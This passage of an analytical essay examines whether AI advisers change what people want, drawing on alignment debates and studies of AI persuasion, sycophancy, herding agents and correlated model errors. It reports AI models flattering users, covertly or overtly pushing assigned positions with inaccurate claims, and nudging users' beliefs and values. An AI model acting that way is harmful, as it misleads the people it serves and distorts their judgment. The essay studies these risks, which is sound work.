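In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Dai raised the problem of speed on a much larger scale. Christiano expected an aligned AI to be cautious, but Dai doubted that this caution would lead to good outcomes for values if other fields were advancing very fast.

He did not spell out the reasoning there, but it follows from his wider concern that AI will speed up technology more than moral and philosophical understanding. Being cautious means putting off a decision until one understands it better. Waiting does little harm if the options stay open and understanding catches up in the meantime. Suppose new technology raises four hard questions a decade and people can think through all four, so that no backlog builds up. If AI increases the number of questions to 40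 and doubles people's capacity to 8, 32 questions are left over, even though people understand more than they ever did. They must then either decide those questions unprepared or do without the technologies that raise them while others go ahead.

The same thing can happen to practical understanding. The job-seeker may need a month to work out what she wants from her life. Without AI, which was Dai's baseline, both offers would have stayed open that long, but if other candidates' agents reply within the hour, she may lose both jobs by waiting.

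In his separate exchange with Dai, Shah answered that the range of things AI does should widen gradually, so that people have time to work out what they want. People would be very averse to risk when answering the AI's questions, and would deliberate for a long time before approving anything that seemed especially consequential. He compared the AI to an employee who knows which decisions to take alone and which to bring to a manager. He suggested that people might, for example, decide to keep developing technology but hold off on colonising space until they had settled the philosophical questions.

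In the speed model, Shah's proposal reduces the number of choices per day and postpones the irreversible ones, which directly addresses both problems. But it depends on how well people judge what they are asked to approve. Dai compared a human being to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests in only a narrow range of situations, and argued that a powerful AI could not safely ask such a judge arbitrary questions. It would have to break a large question into smaller ones that the person could handle. In the permission experiment, people showed a more ordinary form of this weakness, catching even fewer of the dangerous commands after 50 requests. Splitting up a question could make that worse if it produces a long series of requests. Shah, however, had in mind long deliberation over a few large steps, which is closer to reviewing a plan.

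Competition makes gradual expansion harder to maintain. Dai asked what would happen if cautious AIs were at a disadvantage against less cautious ones, and Shah accepted that this would make the problems harder to solve. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, developers who let the automated check replace manual approval submitted about 25% more sets of code changes. Keen developers may have switched first, which would inflate the figure, but a company that saw such an increase would be reluctant to make its staff stop and deliberate. The faster method was also safer in Anthropic's tests, so competition does not always favour recklessness. However, checking whether a command is destructive cannot replace deliberating about whether the goal is a good one.

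Shah was weakly optimistic that people would coordinate to be careful, partly because it is easier to agree on rules that will bind them later than to give up something they already have. Dai thought that coordination would most likely fail and wanted researchers to pursue technical solutions as well. He suggested, among other things, an AI at least as helpful with philosophical questions as with technical ones. A user could ask it whether some new technology was likely to corrupt her.

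Christiano attributed the underlying problem to AI being relatively better at tasks with rapid feedback. He linked this imbalance to the two AI problems he guessed were most serious apart from alignment. One was that AI would give people access to destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating. The other was that AI would help people build new AI that existing alignment methods did not cover, without speeding up alignment work to match.

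This diagnosis suggests a different remedy from Shah's, which is to make AI better at the slow-feedback tasks so that understanding can keep up. Christiano thought two research methods looked promising for this. In iterated amplification, people working with AI helpers break a hard question into easier ones, and researchers train a stronger AI on the results. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges between them. Both are meant to produce a useful verdict before the real-world outcome is known. If such methods worked for personal decisions, an assistant might become as good at predicting the job-seeker's evenings as it is at calculating her tax, and she could find her mistake before making the first choice.

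Competition is also an obstacle here, because customers learn about some qualities of a product faster than others. A developer can show within a day that its agent finishes work faster than a rival's, but it would need years to show that its users are more satisfied with their lives, and by then it would have replaced the model several times. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to first improve what AI already does best.

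## Does the assistant change what people want?

So far the job-seeker has wanted the same things whether or not she consulted an assistant. The baseline argument depends on this, because it compares two ways of serving one set of wants. If the assistant changes those wants, the result can be judged by either the old wants or the new ones, and the two judgments can differ.

Suppose, with new invented figures, that the job near her friends is worth 65 units of well-being to her by her initial priorities, and the better-paid job is worth 55. She spends months planning her career with an assistant that talks mostly about pay and promotion, and she comes to care more about money and less about her evenings. By her new priorities, the better-paid job is worth 66 units and the other one 60, so she takes the better-paid one. That choice leaves her 10 units worse off by her old priorities and 6 units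 better off by her new ones. If a researcher later asks whether she is glad of her choice, she will judge it by her new priorities.

People's wants also change for good reasons. Someone may lose interest in prestige after meeting a few prestigious people. To tell such a change from value drift, a person has to know what she wanted before and why that changed, and self-ignorance makes both hard to know. If she says after some months that money matters more to her than she had realised, she may have discovered an old want, formed a new one, or exchanged one want for another, and all of these can feel like a realisation. Her own explanation is weak evidence of which one happened, since people in the choice-blindness experiments explained choices they had never made. Researchers can measure change without relying on such explanations by recording people's views beforehand and adding a comparison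 group, but the job-seeker has no comparison group and probably no record of her earlier views.

### The valet's lesson

Armstrong illustrated the problem with a valet who serves an ageing billionaire. The billionaire is writing his will and asks for the family photo albums to help him divide his money among his grandnephews. He will not get through them all, so the valet could influence his decision by putting the best photographs of one grandnephew on top. This would plainly be manipulation, and there is a fairly clear way to avoid it. The valet can ask what the billionaire is looking for and bring him a representative selection, which anyone can check against the albums.

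Armstrong then changes the task to choosing a good charity. The billionaire has only a loose collection of ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him before they choose one. The valet might stress low administrative costs, tell moving stories or emphasise the claims of the billionaire's own community. He might steer him towards health, animals or economic development. Armstrong points out that all of these fit the billionaire's undeveloped values, and also his undeveloped ideas about how to form values. The lesson affects both where the money goes and what the billionaire will care about afterwards, and this time there are no albums to check it against. This is an example of the gap Dai described, in which the helper's habits decide whatever the user has left undecided.

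Armstrong concluded that one has to judge an AI by comparing what it leads a person to do, believe and value with some ideal outcome. Shah preferred to judge its motives. If the valet stresses administrative costs because they make charities easier for him to assess, Shah would say that the valet has failed the billionaire. If the valet stresses them because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, Shah would accept it. Ideally, though, the valet would first list the approaches likely to convince the billionaire and ask which the billionaire would endorse.

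Shah's test excludes a valet with purposes of his own, but not one who makes honest mistakes. The billionaire may be frugal about his own dinners without wanting a charity to be frugal about its accountants. If the valet wrongly guesses that he does want this and teaches him well, the billionaire will end up caring about administrative costs and will confirm that the valet understood him.

### An honest teacher with a bias

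Dai described a well-meaning AI that tells its user he probably ought to value something he does not currently value, explains that the question will soon matter, and offers to set out the main arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy is skewed, so it gives some types of argument too much weight and others too little. Its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. The user can ask many questions, get honest answers, find nothing wrong and still be persuaded of something false. Dai thought the same could happen with factual beliefs or choices of strategy.

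The error is hard to correct afterwards because the person who would have to correct it is the one the AI has persuaded. Christiano hoped that corrigibility would have a "basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that started out roughly corrigible would become more so because it would let its user fix its faults. Dai replied that this depends on which user the AI answers to. If it answers to the user as he was before the conversation, nothing pushes the AI back towards his original view once it has persuaded him. If it answers to the current user, as Christiano preferred, it may still become more corrigible, but it can change what he wants and therefore what he corrects. For example, a billionaire who has learnt to care about administrative costs will correct his valet for leaving them out.

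Dai's further worry was that small errors in the AI's understanding of how a user wants to be influenced could snowball into a large amount of value drift. Suppose the billionaire begins with a 10% inclination to leave most of his money to animal charities, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that each conversation with a slightly biased valet raises the odds by 5%:

odds after *n* conversations = starting odds × 1.05ⁿ

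One conversation moves him from 10% to 10.4%, which nobody would notice, but after 50 he is at 56%. Checking along the way does not help much if he compares each conversation only with the one before. For example, he is at 32% after the thirtieth conversation, and the thirty-first moves him by about one percentage point.

This result depends on every error pushing him in the same direction. If each conversation were equally likely to push him up or down, he would typically end up between 7% and 14%. Armstrong similarly described technical measures that might turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk, in which the steps have no consistent direction. Drift also slows if people partly return to their old views. If a tenth of the accumulated shift (on a logarithmic scale) wears off between conversations, the billionaire levels off at about 15% however long the lessons continue. Whether small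 errors add up to a large shift therefore depends on whether the assistant's bias is consistent and how quickly its influence fades, and experiments can measure both.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano's first defence was his proposal to question the AI about its aims. He liked this test because he thought an AI would either be corrigible or lie systematically about what it was doing, with no unclear cases in between.

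Armstrong replied that truthful answers can mislead. A valet who is quietly steering the will could say that he aims to help the billionaire write it as well as he can, and, as Armstrong put it, "That wouldn't even be a lie." Armstrong also thought that the test helped little with the charity lesson, where the valet has to work out the billionaire's preferences. Dai's honest teacher is a clearer example of the difficulty. It falls on the corrigible side of Christiano's line because it tells no lies and hides nothing, but it still changes the user's values for bad reasons.

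Some evidence suggests that asking would help against an AI with an agenda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in earlier research. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them weakened its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a plain label made little difference. But the honest teacher has no intention to persuade. If it truthfully told its user that it wanted to help him understand the question, he would probably trust it more.

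The distinction between persuasion and manipulation does not settle the matter either. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. By this definition the honest teacher only persuades, because its user can inspect each reason. Each reason may be sound, but the teacher weighs them wrongly, which is hard to see without knowing what a less biased teacher would have said.

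Christiano also expected an aligned AI to try to limit its unwanted influence, which gives it an advantage over an advertiser, who tries to have as much influence as possible. Such an AI could warn the billionaire that he has heard mostly about administrative costs, or record what he cared about at the beginning and show it to him later. But it can only limit influence that it recognises. If it believes that administrative costs are the best guide to a good charity, it will think it has educated the billionaire when he becomes interested in them.

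Christiano compared AI with schooling, new kinds of work and declining religion, and said he saw no principled reason to expect the older changes to be good and the AI's to be bad. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats today's values as the natural ones. But the schooling example also shows how hard it can be to notice that values have changed, because nearly everyone who now judges compulsory schooling went to school.

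### When AI sets out to persuade

This would matter little if talking with an AI hardly changed anyone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI models and people who persuade competitively or professionally could change others' views. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

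The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had researched them for about eight hours and could win bonuses. Even so, they moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinion by 6.9 points, and the AI moved it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised funds for years. They gave about 15p more after talking with the AI than after talking with a canvasser.

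The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since been coached. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had heard.

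The AI in these experiments was not intent-aligned towards the people it talked to. Researchers had told it which position to push, whatever the participant wanted, whereas an intent-aligned assistant would have no position to push. The experiments were also about government policy, and people may hold views on policy more or less firmly than views about their own lives. But the mechanism is relevant to Dai's case. A sincere assistant explaining charities to a billionaire also sends long replies full of facts within seconds. If people are persuaded by the volume of facts, thoroughness may be enough to make the assistant's biases convincing. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and someone who asks for a lesson presumably knows little.

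The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations. A single conversation seems unlikely to change a person's values permanently, but the influence has less time to fade if the person talks to an assistant every day.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the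 single open conversation shifted it by 21.

Small pushes in one direction over two months had almost no combined effect, which is evidence against the idea that small influences simply build up over time. But the chatbot could push only when the policy came up, and most people probably discuss economic policy with a chatbot less often than their own plans. The ordinary chatbot may also have influenced people, but the experiment could not detect this because every group used a chatbot. The covert chatbot, like those in the debating experiments, was not an intent-aligned assistant, because someone other than its users had instructed it to work against their views.

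Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with openly persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have one. This is less reassuring when people seek out the conversation, as the billionaire did when he asked for his lesson. People who do not know what they want are likely to start long conversations about that. If their assistant is intent-aligned, it will not be pushing an agenda, but they will be giving it their full attention.

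Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, there should be signs of it working, and he finds none. This is a good reason not to apply the experimental figures directly to elections. His argument applies less to personal advice, because a campaign has to find people willing to listen, while an assistant's users have come to it for help. Most participants in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed the advice.

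### Influence without an aim

Sycophancy is a more likely source of influence in an ordinary assistant, because nobody has to instruct a model to flatter. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and others that are now old, endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

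Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants, to measure how such replies affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with either a sycophantic AI or one that disapproved of what they had done. The sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as leading commercial models do. Those who used it rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

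The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, much as nobody brought up the job-seeker's friends when comparing her offers. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI thought less of the advice, but it influenced them just as much.

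It is debatable whether a sycophantic assistant is intent-aligned. A person who asks whether she behaved badly presumably wants to know, and an assistant that tells her what she would like to hear puts winning her approval ahead of answering her question. Yet judging by her ratings, it would seem to have given her what she wanted. Developers often train models on such ratings, so an assistant can learn to flatter even when its developers sincerely try to make it helpful. People who can't tell flattery from a fair judgment will reward the flattery, so their self-ignorance affects the assistant as well as themselves.

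Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in real use. They had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people held with it during one week in December 2025, looking for three risks:

- The user might come to believe something false about the world.
- The user might hand moral judgments over to the AI.
- The user might let the AI take decisions that ought to express her own values.

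Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. So the risk was highest in the personal matters where people are most likely to be wrong about their own needs.

The AI rarely invented things outright. More often it agreed with a belief the user already held, most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. The user built on this agreement and came back for more, and the distortion grew over the course of most of these groups of conversations. Moral judgments followed a steadier pattern, in which people asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had been wrong, the AI gave a confident verdict, and they seldom objected.

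Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened. They found signs of people adopting distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of people acting against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then said they regretted it because it did not sound like them. The researchers found no clear case in this sample of someone's value judgments becoming distorted. They warn against taking comfort from this, because their method relies on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. Someone who notices that a message does not sound like her may still see a value she has since adopted as her own.

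Users show the same blind spot when they rate exchanges. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got above-average approval. Approval was also above average when users had evidently come to believe something false, but well below average when they had gone against their own values on the AI's advice, probably because many regretted it. A developer who relied on these ratings would learn about the bad messages but not the false beliefs. People choose which exchanges to rate, so the sample is not typical of all use.

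These findings do not measure added risk, because Sharma and colleagues did not compare users with people who had no assistant. Without one, someone who suspected that her colleagues were conspiring against her might have found a forum that agreed, and someone who wanted to hear that her partner was in the wrong might have called a loyal friend. The researchers also saw only single conversations and could not follow anyone over time. Their figures show how often a conversation went in a worrying direction, which is useful for improving the assistant, but not whether its users would have been better off without it.

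### Does flattery preserve mistakes or harden them?

A defender of the baseline argument could accept all this evidence about sycophancy and still say that a sycophantic assistant is useless but adds no new risk. On this view, the user is already mistaken, the assistant agrees with her, and she keeps a mistake she would have had anyway.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It treats sycophancy as a bias in the evidence people see. A sycophantic assistant draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user's belief were true, rather than from the world as it is. Even a perfectly rational person who did not know this would become more confident in a false belief, because every example would be accurate and most would support it.

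An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the job-seeker is 60% confident that the better-paid job will suit her, and she is wrong. Of the facts she could learn about such a job, 80% would be encouraging if it suited her and 40% if it did not. Each encouraging fact should therefore double her odds that the job will suit her, and each discouraging one should divide them by three. Ten facts drawn fairly would include about four encouraging ones, and her confidence would fall to 3%. A sycophantic assistant picks facts as if she were right, so about eight of the ten are encouraging, and her confidence rises to 98%. On her own, she might look a little harder for good news than for bad and find six encouraging facts out of ten, which would leave her at 54%. In this example, the assistant leaves her much more confident in her mistake than she would be on her own,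 without telling her anything false.

In the accompanying experiment, people tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. Among those who used an unmodified GPT model, confidence in their answers rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. They did worse than people who saw random sequences that obeyed the true rule, which kept contradicting those people's expectations. This supports the idea that flattery can make people more sure of a mistake, but number puzzles are very different from career choices. The random sequences also gave people better evidence than most would collect for themselves, so that group doesn't show how people would choose without an assistant.

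Cheng and colleagues' experiments leave a similar doubt because they compared a flattering AI with a disapproving one. The gap between the groups might come from flattery making people surer, disapproval making them less sure, or both. The researchers suggest that uncritical agreement that passes for neutral advice may leave people worse off than if they had not asked. That is plausible, but the experiments had no group without advice to test this.

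Whether hardening does any damage depends on what people's second thoughts are worth. Take the 100 job-seekers again, and suppose that 50 of them lean towards the wrong job at first. On their own, 15 of these think better of it, while 5 of the others talk themselves out of the right job. That leaves 40 in the wrong job, as in the earlier example. An assistant that convinces all of them that their first idea was sound leaves 50 there. It has given nobody a new want or a new idea, but the expected harm per person rises from 4 units to 5:

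added risk of reassurance = (chance of a good second thought − chance of a bad one) × harm of a wrong choice

Flattery leaves the risk unchanged only if people's second thoughts are no better than chance at catching bad decisions. It could even reduce risk for an anxious person who abandons good decisions. But most people probably reconsider for a reason, such as a dull visit to the city they plan to move to or a friend's silence on hearing the plan, and then reassurance does harm. It also delays their noticing a mistake, which matters more if an AI agent is acting on the decision in the meantime.

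An assistant cannot avoid the problem by keeping its opinions to itself. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version of their AI partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. If the job-seeker says prestige matters most and the assistant goes ahead with the comparison without comment, she may well assume it agrees. To prevent that, the assistant would have to raise an objection, and choosing which one gives it some of the valet's power over what she comes to want.

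## What changes when millions of people take the same advice?

The baseline argument concerns one user at a time, so it could be right about each user and still leave out a risk that users face together. OpenAI's head of consumer products put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report, gives about a billion monthly users each for Google's Gemini and Meta's assistant. These counts overlap, and many users want a recipe or a translation rather than advice about their lives. Still, if even one in a hundred ChatGPT users asks what to do about a job or a marriage, 12 million people are consulting the same adviser.

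### How shared mistakes add up

Suppose that a million people each have a 1% chance of making a bad choice, with or without an assistant. The expected number of bad choices is 10,000 in both cases, so the added risk is zero. But the actual number may stray much further from 10,000 in one case than in the other. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of choosing badly, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then:

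variance of the number of bad choices = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The correlation is 0 if people's mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make mistakes together. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of bad choices typically falls from its average. With independent errors it is about 100, so the number of bad choices almost always lies between 9,700 and 10,300. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 9,950.

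Even a correlation of 0.01 between users' bad choices can mean that far more people choose badly in some years than in others. Suppose a million people use an assistant that works well in 99 years out of 100, when each user has a 0.9% chance of choosing badly. In the remaining year, a fault raises that chance to 10.9%. A user who does not know which kind of year is coming faces a 1% chance, and the correlation between any two users is 0.01. About 9,000 people choose badly in a normal year, and about 109,000 do in the faulty one.

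Having more users does not make errors with a common cause cancel out. When errors are independent, the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of the number of users, *N*, so they increasingly cancel out as the group grows. When errors have a common cause, it grows almost in proportion to *N*, so a billion users are no better protected than a million.

### When the spread matters

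If every bad choice does the same harm whatever other people do, expected harm doesn't depend on how the bad choices are spread across the years. The 99 slightly better years exactly make up for the terrible one, so the baseline argument still holds.

Advice that would suit one person can leave her worse off when many people follow it and compete for the same things. A better-paid job in another city might suit a job-seeker well if she were the only one to move. But if an assistant persuades 50,000 others to move there that year, rents rise and she may be worse off than if she had stayed, even though she was right about her own needs.

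Harm can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose careers and debt advisers can help 20,000 people a year recover from a bad choice. If errors are independent, everyone who needs help gets it, but in a faulty year 89,000 people go without. Or suppose total harm is proportional to the square of the number of bad choices. Expected harm is then proportional to the variance plus the square of the average. A correlation of 0.01 between errors raises that sum from about 100 million to 199 million, so expected harm nearly doubles even though each person's chance of a bad choice stays the same.

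People also discover their mistakes by seeing how different choices turn out for others. The job-seeker might have learnt from a colleague who had moved that the evenings were lonely, or from one who had turned down a similar offer that staying had left them content. If everyone takes the better-paid job, nobody can describe the alternative, so a shared mistake removes some of the evidence that would expose it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a similar problem in hiring, where employers who all use one algorithm tend to pick familiar kinds of candidate and learn little about the others. A forum post, *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, raises a related worry about morality. It argues that if developers build a model to promote one moral aim, millions of users may become committed to that aim without having chosen it. Value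 drift would then be harder to notice, because fewer people would still hold the old values.

### Two roads and one warning

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) show how sensible individual reasoning can produce a bad result for a group. Their game has two identical roads. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so everyone's trip takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road. Fifty agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Each agent knew its own recent travel times and received a daily message.

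When the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the same information and switch to that road, which might become congested. About 96% of the agents ended up on the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. Hardly any did, even when the researchers extended the game to 100 rounds.

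Each agent's reasoning was plausible, since a driver who alone expects a rush should avoid it. But nearly all of them expected it, so the rush never came. The agents also did badly without any message, averaging 96 minutes because almost all of them changed roads every day. The warning therefore kept them from benefiting from the tip, but it did not create their tendency to think alike.

Groups of people did much better than groups of agents. In 12 groups of 20 people, trips averaged 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning, and 62.0 minutes when the message gave only the previous day's travel times. In agent groups of the same size, the averages were 96 and 73 minutes, respectively. Not everyone was good at predicting traffic, but some people nearly always took the recommended road, others nearly always avoided it, and the two tendencies roughly balanced across the groups. In contrast, 98 of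 100 agents that received the warning took the recommended road less than a tenth of the time.

Ezaki and colleagues consider this variety a plausible reason for the people's success, though they did not test it separately. Another of their results also suggests that variety helps. When they gave the warning to only five of the 20 agents and travel times to the rest, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when they warned nobody and 95 when they warned everybody.

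They then put a further 240 people in groups with agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. These were the average travel times in minutes:

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people gradually discovered that one road was reliably emptier, and in groups with 15 agents they took it 91% of the time. This kept the group average far below that of agents alone, but the agents fared worse than the people. If each agent had been driving for a client, the clients would have been late while the people who chose for themselves arrived early. In the earlier job application example, the person without an assistant lost out. Which side loses seems to depend on whether success comes from doing what others do or from doing something different.

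The effect was weaker in other models. The warning made agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the recommended road more, but it lengthened their trips by only about three and five minutes, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini did better under the warning when it could reason before answering, averaging 70 to 75 minutes. Yet agents based on a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even when they received only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. So a better model does not always solve the problem. The instructions may have made the problem worse, because they told every agent to consider how others might react.

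### Following the crowd

Agents can also come to agree by watching one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents built on 13 models each saw 48 titles, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Some groups chose independently. Others saw a running count of earlier recommendations, with the songs listed either in random order or with the most popular first.

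When the agents saw the counts, their choices moved away from what the same model had recommended independently. With songs in random order, the average shift was about nine times as large as it was for people in Music Lab, and with popular songs first, it was about four times as large. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back toward what people liked when they chose independently. The AI groups showed no consistent shift back, and where popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero.

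More capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general index of ability and its divergence from independent judgment was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random. GPT-5 almost matched the human level when popular songs came first. This variation is a good reason not to treat the average result as a fixed fact about AI, although the stronger models did not reliably correct themselves either. The comparison with people is loose because the original participants listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics.

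Both experiments test agents that make choices, not people who take advice. A person can ignore advice or combine it with information the model lacks. An assistant may also adapt to the person it is advising, as the chatbot did in Maier and colleagues' experiment on charity. The driving and music results therefore apply most directly when people let agents act for them. Judging the risk from advice also requires knowing whether models make the same mistakes with different people and whether those people follow the advice.

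### How alike are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the model Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

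These figures are hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same question are likely to resemble each other. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the prompt. They conclude that the published evidence does not settle whether the hivemind is real.

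AI models give some answers very often. When researchers asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. That repetition harms nobody. Similar advice is dangerous only if it is wrong, or if people cannot all follow it at once, so tests of shared errors are more informative than tests of shared wording.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one large set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Progress may therefore not solve the problem, because the mistakes that better models still make tend to be the same ones.

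*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, finding that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4%. A job-seeker who checks her assistant's advice with a second assistant may therefore get less protection than she expects. If both advise her as though people adapt quickly to a new city, their agreement will make her more confident but won't reduce her risk.

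Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions about real events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the human figures come from other research and the measure produces some correlation of its own. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would miss by the same amount in the same direction on every question.

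These numbers measure how often models fail together on the same question, so they can't be used for ρ in the formula, which describes how often users choose badly together. Users have different circumstances and ask different questions, and the details in their messages can change the advice a great deal, as they did in Choukhmane and colleagues' study of financial advice. That should lower the correlation, but even a correlation of 0.01 has a large effect, so it would have to fall nearly to zero to remove the concern.

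### Can better advice make a group worse off?

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing goes wrong with the algorithm.

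In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that under plausible conditions both firms will rationally choose the algorithm, yet the two people they hire will be worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgment. This happens because the second firm to hire uses the same list as the first and repeats its mistakes, whereas firms that rank candidates separately assess the pool independently.

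In a small example of this loss, two firms each hire one of three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 points, and a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If each firm ranks the candidates on its own and puts the best one first 57% of the time, the two hires are worth 12.42 points in total. If an algorithm puts the best one first 59% of the time, both firms have reason to adopt it, but the total falls to 12.33. Each firm has made the better choice given what the other is doing, yet both end up slightly worse off. A much more accurate algorithm would leave them better off.

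So the theory proves that such a loss is possible, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms act on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. It leaves other models of monoculture to future research.

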